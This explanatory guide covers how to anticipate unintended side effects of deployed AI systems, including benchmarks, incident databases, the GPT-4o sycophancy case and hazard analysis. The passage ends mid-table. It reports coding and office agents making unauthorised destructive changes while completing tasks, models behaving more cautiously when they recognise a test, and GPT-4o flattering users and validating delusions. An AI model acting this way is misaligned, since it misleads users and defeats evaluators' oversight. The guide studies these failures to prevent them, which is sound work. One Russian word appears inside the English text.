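# Anticipating Unintended Side Effects of Deployed AI Systems

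## Why some effects appear only after release

A side effect of an AI system is a consequence of its use that its developers did not intend, whether or not the system did its job. A navigation app that saves drivers two minutes each by sending them down a quiet street has done its job, but the added traffic on that street is a side effect. Developers test for side effects before release and monitor for them afterward. Testing catches many, but others depend on conditions that do not exist until people use the system. The methods for anticipating these effects borrow from safety engineering, statistics, drug trials and the social sciences.

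### Terms

A hazard is a condition of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a hospital chatbot answering questions about drug doses without knowing the patient's weight. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose but a nurse notices before administering it, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents are counted, such as miles driven or conversations held. It is needed to interpret the count, since twelve incidents in a thousand conversations is a far higher rate than twelve in a billion.

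The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes official definitions that separate actual harm (an incident) from potential harm (a hazard). It lists four kinds of harm: to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, and to property, communities or the environment. It классifies near misses as hazards, but separating them is more useful because a hazard can go unnoticed for years, while a near miss happens at a specific time and someone usually sees it.

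Their definition of an incident also includes deliberate misuse, which is a different problem from side effects. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails intends the harm, and a developer can look for such misuse by checking for bad requests. A side effect may not involve a bad request. If someone uses a system outside its purpose without ill will, such as by asking a homework tutor about chest pains, any resulting harm counts as a side effect.

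Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that unless someone fixes the intention in advance, people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as unintended. A developer who wants an honest count of side effects therefore has to write down, before release, what the system is for. An unintended effect can still be foreseen. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. Anticipation mostly consists of identifying unintended effects in advance, so that somebody can give a warning.

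### Effects that a better test would catch

Some side effects reach users only because nobody checked for them. Developers usually score an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line or an email account) by whether it finished the task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents twice, once for completing the task and once for causing a particular piece of damage. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same lines again. The agent met that requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked for, and the task still counted as a success.

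Across the benchmark, agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing such damage. The 37% figure does not indicate how often agents avoid damage in everyday use, because the team reworded ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until an agent both succeeded and did damage, and then kept the 150 highest-scoring examples out of 1,046. The figure does show that completing a task is very little evidence about the state of the rest of the disk.

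*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, all since superseded, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task explicitly lists the changes the user has authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question, but the scoring counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. Without those tasks, the figure falls to 4.1%. The remaining tasks also contain deliberate traps, so the rate may be lower in ordinary office work. Even so, 4.1% is about one successful run in 25, which is too often for an assistant with unsupervised access to customer records.

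Machine-learning researchers use the phrase "negative side effects" in a narrower sense that fits the emptied file exactly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses it for the damage an agent does to parts of its surroundings that its objective leaves out. The paper's example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way.

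They suggested penalising an agent for its impact on its surroundings, but noted that an agent that loses reward for every departure from the starting state will also resist changes that other people make. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviews several later versions of the penalty, including attainable utility preservation, which penalises any change that reduces the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and noted that this can give it a new incentive to interfere with events around it. Großmann judges that such methods can reduce side effects in controlled settings but are much harder to implement in open social ones. That seems fair, since nobody has a list of the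 future tasks that matter to a town. Benchmarks now also measure the side effects of agents that handle real files and mail.

### Effects that need a release

A more thorough test would have caught the emptied file, but even a thorough test will miss an effect whose cause is absent when the test is run. This commonly happens in four ways.

Failures too rare to show up in testing can happen regularly once a system is widely used. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a developer who reads ten thousand test conversations will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases daily. Wide use also means that failures affect more people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing Ethical Technology Requires Systems for Anticipation and Resilience* gives the example of a school system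 that buys software to detect cheating in exams. Students and their families have to live with the software's decisions, though they had no say in buying it. Bad judgement in the software affects every school that bought it, while a single teacher's bad judgement affects one classroom.

Once released, a system encounters cases that differ from those in its training or testing, a problem known as distribution shift. Andrews cites a computerised system for entering doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose significantly after its introduction. According to the account he quotes, this was because the system did not perform in real situations as people had anticipated, though a before-and-after comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

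A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Großmann describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model is more cautious because it recognises the test, its score will overstate its caution with real users.

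Some effects appear only after release because people change what they do once a system is available. Public agencies accept comments and applications from anyone, and they can handle the volume because each one takes time to write. With a language model, one person can send hundreds. Großmann uses this case to argue that many institutions depend on friction that AI removes. Each submission may be lawful and well written, but the agency still cannot read them all. A developer could test the model's writing for months without finding this problem, because it comes from the number of submissions.

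Sometimes a system's outputs change the people or data that later shape its inputs, which creates a feedback loop. Predictive policing is the standard example. Software sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the software learns from their records and sends still more officers. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that the loop can keep escalating even when the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever officers patrol.

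Finally, many copies of a system can meet the same condition at once. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Human traders make different mistakes on different days, but the same market news can trigger this flaw on the same morning at every firm that uses the tool. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes many copies or parts fail together. A test of one copy would show one firm's loss, but not what happens to prices when all the firms sell together.

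AI systems also interact with other kinds of systems. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from an outside supplier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. His passing remark about stress becomes a formal report. Each component may have worked as its supplier promised, and each supplier sees only its own part.

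The story is invented, but some experimental evidence supports the general point. Shen and colleagues (2026), whose work Großmann summarises, compared single agents with organisations of several agents. They built both from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic, an AI developer, sets for its Claude models. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that nobody had established that the single agents were faultless, so the experiment cannot show that good agents become a bad group, but it does suggest that testing agents one at a time is not enough.

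### Merton and Collingridge

This also happens outside software. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate acts have results that nobody expected. People lack knowledge. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the intended result so badly that they do not consider the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it concerns, so that it fails to come true.

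More testing helps fill gaps in a team's knowledge, but it does much less for a team that has a launch date and would rather not find problems. Several methods for anticipating side effects are therefore rules about who may approve a release, and on what evidence.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily steer a technology only while they know too little about its harms to justify steering it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this argument to AI, putting it as "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the motor car. Its design was easy to change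 in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol, but is very hard to change now that everyone knows about it.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. His best-known remedy was to stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions that are easy to correct because mistakes show up quickly and can be undone at little expense. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point to other remedies that they say later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error.

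Croy has a good objection to the best-known remedy, which is to make systems easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend, since the mistakes to come might be trivial. Croy's answer is that developers can usually predict something. For example, someone in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than someone in 1908 could forecast those of the motor car.

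This seems right for AI as well. A new language model resembles its predecessor in many respects, and the developer may have records of how people used the predecessor. The other half of the dilemma is also less severe for software, since a developer who still has the old model can restore it far faster than a carmaker can rebuild a fleet. But restoring the old model does not reverse the changes people have made around the new one, such as a call centre letting its staff go.

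### The order of the work

A developer preparing a release, or an outsider reviewing one, can work through a series of questions. The questions roughly follow the order of the release, but in practice a team goes through them more than once, because every correction adds to the record of past incidents.

1. What has already gone wrong with systems like this one, and out of how much use?
2. Which conditions in the system or its surroundings could lead to harm, and to whom?
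3. How does the new model behave when it faces the kind of requests that real users have made before?
4. How often should one expect the failures that are too rare to appear in any test?
5. Who gets the system first, and what result would stop it from going to the next group?
6. Once people are using it, what does the developer watch, and who has to act on a warning?
7. What might change slowly, or among people who never touch the system, and what comparison would reveal it?
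8. When something does go wrong, how quickly can the developer change or withdraw the system, and who needs to hear about it?

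## Learning from past incidents

A team preparing a release can begin by studying what has already gone wrong in similar systems. It can analyze a single incident to find the causes, or read hundreds of incidents to look for patterns. The team will usually learn more from one well-documented incident, because the large public collections are unreliable for judging how often problems occur.

### Taking one incident apart

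A useful investigation has five steps.

1. Build a timeline from dated records, such as messages, test results and release logs, and start it well before the harm.
2. List everything that contributed, including decisions and incentives as well as faults in the software.
3. Find the warning signals that existed at the time, and who had them.
4. Take each check that the system passed and ask why it missed the problem.
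5. Turn the answers into a new test, and run that test on the version that failed.

After a team writes a test for an incident, it is important to run the test on the old version. If the faulty version passes, either the test is bad or the team has misunderstood the incident.

The main trap is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an ending, and they rated it as more likely than people who had not been told one did, even when it was false.

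An investigator who knows that a release caused harm can mistake one worried email for a clear warning, even if it was one of a hundred that year. It helps to rely on documents written before the harm, since people's memories shift to fit the outcome. It also helps to look at releases that went well. If testers complained just as much before those, nobody could have known from the complaints that this release should be stopped.

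### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of one of its failures, so that failure is a good case for trying the method. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

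The timeline should start in March, when, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

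When OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

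Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the candid answer wins 0.75 to 0.63. Lowering the main signal's weight to 80% still leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.66. A second change of the same size lowers the weight to 70%, and the flattering answer wins 0.69 to 0.65, even though a team that tested either change alone would have found no problem.

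OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch. It used four kinds of check, and each had a reason for missing the problem.

| Check | What it covered | Result | Why it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good | No set measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch | Flattering an ordinary user was not among the harms that could block a release |
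| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and unease alone could not block a launch |
| A/B test (some users get the new version, the rest keep the old) | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it | Users often like flattery |

The A/B test deserves the most attention because it was not an independent check on the training. It measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. A model that learns to collect thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. Users' taste for agreement undermined both the training and the test, which makes this a common-cause failure. A developer who adds a reward signal should therefore evaluate the result with a measure that is not part of that signal.

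Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and sycophancy did not come up explicitly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says the team responsible for the model's tone called the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The company either had the correct diagnosis before launch and overruled it, as The Decoder's account implies, or had only a vague concern, as its own account implies.

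Hindsight bias matters most in judging the testers' vague unease. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to its testers, and perhaps it should have. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the unease was a real warning or something testers usually felt before a release.

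The missing sycophancy evaluation is much harder to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, though their work had not yet entered the release process. There was also a public warning in 2023 research by Anthropic, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which found that models of human preference often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. OpenAI could have seen, without knowing the outcome, that its written rule had no test. A developer can look for such gaps at any time by checking, for each rule in its policy, which test would fail if the model broke it.

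### Whether the changes worked

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for interested users and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

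Sycophancy fell in OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, according to company results quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the model on the forum LessWrong. On a fixed set of messages that could prompt sycophantic replies, the score dropped from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. But GPT-5 also had a great deal of new training, so it is unclear from these figures how much the new review process contributed.

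Later releases give better evidence on the process. When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal, it announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Such a test had been missing in April, when the same kind of change caused the trouble. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the announcement but complains that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it had not appeared before. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company had also built evaluations for emotional reliance, which in April had been only a research project.

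*GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a more worrying possibility: training against sycophancy that people can recognise may leave the kind they can't, and users would be worse off because they wouldn't notice it. The falling sycophancy scores can't rule this out, since a grader only marks down the flattery it detects. Measuring outcomes as well as replies would partly address this, for instance by checking whether people who asked for advice on a bad plan went ahead with it.

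The March emails are another reason to doubt that the rollback fixed the whole problem. People wrote them weeks before the update, so the update cannot have caused the conversations they described. Restoring the earlier version removed what the update had added, but it would not have removed a problem that already existed.

### How incidents reach a database

A team without a detailed account of a failure like its own can turn to public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, which human editors check and group into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these volunteers submit what they happen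 to come across, so the collection partly reflects their reading habits.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically sorts clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories, using language models. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The software groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident can enter the monitor as a new incident.

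Duplicates and general articles about a problem inflate the monitor's counts considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed the duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

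The collections are more useful for learning how harm comes about. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 cases and identified six mechanisms, three of them intentional. The unintentional ones are failures of the AI system, failures of the people supervising it, and what she calls integration harm, where a system works as designed but causes harm in the setting where it is used. For example, Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to predicted customer numbers. The software did this, but it left workers with constantly changing schedules and unpredictable incomes.

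In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to failures of the AI system, more than to any other mechanism. She warns that integration harm is probably under-represented because it is less newsworthy. This bias is a problem for developers looking for side effects, since integration harm is the kind that can occur even when a system passes every technical test.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database.

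- Detection: somebody can notice the harm.
- Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system played a part.
- Recording: somebody writes it down, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

If each of six filters passes half of the events that reach it, one in 64 events ends up in the database, so the loss can be large even when no single filter is severe.

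The bigger difficulty is that some harms are more likely than others to pass the filters. Suppose that a shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters. About 53% of such events would enter the database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. The applicants do not know why the bank refused them, no single applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about it. If such an event has a 20% chance of passing each filter, only one in 15,625 would enter the database. If both kinds of event were equally common, the database would contain about 8,300 chatbot replies for every credit refusal.

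Some harms go undetected because no single event looks wrong. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation described by Hoffmann found that it had led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers therefore reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest. No caller could have known that the police were late because they were answering a ShotSpotter alert in another neighbourhood. Finding the cause required comparing response times across the city.

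### From counts to rates

These filters are one reason why a count of incidents is not a measure of risk. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of recording

A count of incidents can double because twice as many people use the system, because each use has become twice as dangerous, or because journalists have become twice as likely to report an incident. To estimate the danger of each use, an analyst has to divide the count by the amount of use and by the chance that an incident is recorded. That chance is almost never known. It cancels out of a comparison between two years if it stayed the same, but with AI it rarely has.

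Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. Their worked example covers conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

No public source gives the number of harmful conversations, so the estimate relies on partial sources. It combines OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with figures for ChatGPT's users, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the proportion of its users in the United States. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's test results implied that about 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August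 and September, and 8% after that. Applying these rates gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (relevant conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (conversations with a bad reply) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose by two-thirds, while the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. A regulator deciding how many crisis counsellors the country needs should use the total, and a developer checking whether its safeguards are improving should use the rate.

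The arithmetic is correct, but the example is weaker evidence than it seems. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by OpenAI's share of bad replies, so dividing by exposure gives that share back. The whole improvement comes from one company's tests, applied to every chatbot on the market. Those tests also used conversations that OpenAI had described as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for errors in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, and about a 10% chance that both had grown. They assigned the remaining probability to the data being inconclusive.

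Reporting delay needs a different correction, because recent months always look safer than they were. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, although a local station had reported his arrest in October 2022. Epidemiologists correct for late reports by nowcasting. They use older cases to estimate what fraction of reports usually arrives within a given time, then scale up the recent count. If 40% of incidents reach a database within three months and it holds eight from three months ago, the estimate for that month is 20.

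Media attention is the hardest of the three to correct for. The usual approach is to measure public interest, for example by the number of Google searches on the subject, and subtract the part of the count that rises and falls with it. But people also search for a subject because something has happened, so the correction can remove part of a true increase along with the false one.

### A check against mandatory records

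Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied all three ideas and then tested the result. Health agencies never know exactly how many people have an infection, so they judge which phase an outbreak is in and act on that. Abraham and colleagues defined six phases for a type of AI incident:

- no evidence that it occurs
- rare
- expanding rapidly
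- widespread without effective controls
- widespread but contained
- rare because controls work

They tried this on autonomous vehicles because California has a nearly complete record of their collisions. Companies testing these vehicles there must report every collision within ten days, as well as their mileage. The AI Incident Database held 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The mean delay between event and report was 170 days, but their fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so most reports came quickly and a few came very late.

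Abraham and colleagues then assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the database and once from California's records, and compared the two across 85 months. They agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the gain over chance as a share of the largest gain possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

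A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The monthly totals were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for a two-month delay.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the database, which held no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were assigned to a phase that never occurred in California's records, so they could not match. But even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only about a third of the time. The mismatch could also be systematic rather than random. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions then fell almost to zero, while incidents in the database rose because the press was writing about Cruise.

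Incident counts can't show whether each autonomous mile is becoming safer without data on how many miles were driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles, with a downward trend. However, the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the rate divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

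Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the data, with statistical models only assisting them. They show how a person who knows the industry could pick out three turning points from the database alone: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, an injury crash in 2022 that revealed Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's exit in 2023. The advice is sensible, but this demonstration is weak support for it. They already knew what had happened, so the demonstration is as open to hindsight bias as any other investigation. In a fair test, experts would name the current phase of several technologies now, and their answers would be scored in two years.

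### Company filings and children's incidents

Companies know about their own failures before newspapers do, so they might be a better source. Legal duties to report AI incidents are still narrow, but American securities law already requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether incidents appear in these disclosures. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted both into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents (kappa 0.92). For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had ever mentioned that type of risk.

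In half of the cases, the company's filings had never covered the type of risk involved. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the press. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and its parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that kind of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search ranking cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings did not mention that kind of risk before or after.

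Listed companies' filings omit most harms to society because securities law requires them to disclose what matters to investors. A chatbot that insults students can cost Alphabet money, but a Turkish newspaper losing its readers probably will not. The share of all incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026, but for harms to society it barely moved, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. These figures understate how much companies leave out, because any mention of the general type of risk counted as disclosure. They also exclude private developers such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

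Allmendinger and colleagues also looked for signs of learning. When a company had not mentioned the type of risk before an incident, it added that risk to its filings afterward in only 9% of cases. Companies may still have learned lessons and kept them in internal reviews like OpenAI's, but other developers cannot learn them from the filings.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same three collections to study the narrower question of how AI systems harm children. It found 1,331 incidents and assigned each a single main cause.

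| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or designed the product around the model | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Faults in the model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that a developer who tests only the model is examining about a seventh of the problem. But the causes are hard to separate, and two independent coders agreed only moderately on them. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues recorded this as a fault in the model, but they also note that the error was an ordinary one and became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted. If the incident were classified by that missing step, it would move to the top row. Many incidents could move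 in this way, so the table is best read as evidence that deployment matters a great deal, not as a measurement of how much.

Among harms to individual children, sexualised images were the most common type, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction and compulsive use. Compulsive use is not necessarily four times rarer, because it is less likely to be reported. A fake nude image of a classmate is a single event with a date, a victim and usually a police report. A child's dependence on a chatbot grows in private over months, with no single event that would lead someone to call a journalist, and each evening's conversation may be harmless when read by itself.

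The three databases tend to include gradual harms only when they end in a sudden event. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who over several months formed an attachment to a character on the chatbot service Character.AI, and who died by suicide in 2024. The record exists because he died and the press reported it. Had he lived, his months of dependence would probably not appear in any of the databases, and the same must be true of many children in that position now.

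A developer who finds no incidents of some slow harm should therefore check that harm against the six filters before treating the lack of incidents as reassuring. If the harm would not pass the detection filter, more years of news reports will not help. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. OpenAI's 0.15% figure came from such data. Applied to the roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, it amounts to well over a million people a week.

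## Analysing hazards before release

Records of past incidents show what went wrong with other systems, often in other settings. A team can also search its own design for hazards before anyone uses the system. This is easiest early on, when changing the design only means editing a document.

### Where the system should work

Engineers who build self-driving cars begin by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend a system to work safely. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Once the engineers have written down the roads, speeds and weather they designed the car for, anyone can ask what it will do in other conditions.

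Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the idea to other kinds of AI. Her list covers the application, the people involved (including those the data describe), the data and interfaces, the groups with legally protected characteristics, and assets such as money or equipment. For a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, part of the domain might read as follows:

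- chats in English, with adults, about their own orders
- orders from the past 90 days worth less than $500
- refunds of up to $100 without a supervisor's approval
- at most 2,000 chats a day, with a supervisor always on duty

Each line of the domain description should be specific enough for a person to check. A tester can check "orders from the past 90 days", but "ordinary customer questions" is too vague. The team also has to decide what the agent does when a conversation leaves the domain, because customers can type anything. For example, a customer who opens a chat about a faulty kettle may go on to mention that it scalded her son.

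A hazard analysis starts by stating the system's domain, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many possible applications for its safety to be assessed as a whole, and that each intended use needs its own assessment. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Her advice suits a company that builds a refund agent on another developer's model. It helps the model's developer less, since people use a general chatbot for whatever occurs to them. The developer can still analyse the most common uses one by one, but the rest will have no stated domain.

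### Who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. It can therefore catch integration harm, in which a system works as designed but still does damage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites an American model that chose patients for extra medical care, using past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but checking how well the model predicted spending would not have revealed the problem.

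STPA has four steps.

1. **Losses and hazards.** Decide what the people involved must not lose, then list the states of the system that could lead to each loss. Draw a boundary around the parts the team can change.
2. **The control map.** Draw every person, team and program that can act on another. Mark each action, and the feedback that the controller gets in return.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, consider four cases: the controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or carries on too long.
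4. **Loss scenarios.** Work out why a controller might do this. It may lack feedback, have a wrong picture of the situation or depend on a broken part. Then write a requirement that would prevent it.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) turned these steps into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guide for people with no training in system safety. It is based on three cases: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps needed few changes. The main one was to widen the list of losses beyond deaths and injuries to include poor performance, such as wasted time, and social losses, such as the loss of patients' privacy or artists' creativity.

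In one of their unsafe control actions, the team preparing data for the sepsis model includes a variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well in tests by picking up that suspicion, yet be useless on the ward, where it has to raise the alarm before the doctor suspects anything.

The evidence for PHASE itself is thin. Rismani and colleagues judged its benefits from their own analyses and had only four graduate students try an early draft. They also acknowledge that the method describes every relationship as control and feedback, which poorly suits people who make a decision together.

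### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose the refund agent works for an online marketplace where small sellers pay for refunds on their goods. This invented example follows the real steps of a hazard analysis.

**Step 1.** The team lists three losses: customers lose money they are owed, the marketplace loses money, and honest sellers lose their income. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: a customer who is owed a refund does not get it.
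- H2: a customer gets the same refund twice.
- H3: a seller's record includes refunds for problems the seller did not cause.

**Step 2.** The team draws the control map, which also fits in a table.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy team | Write the agent's refund rules | Weekly refund total and customer ratings |
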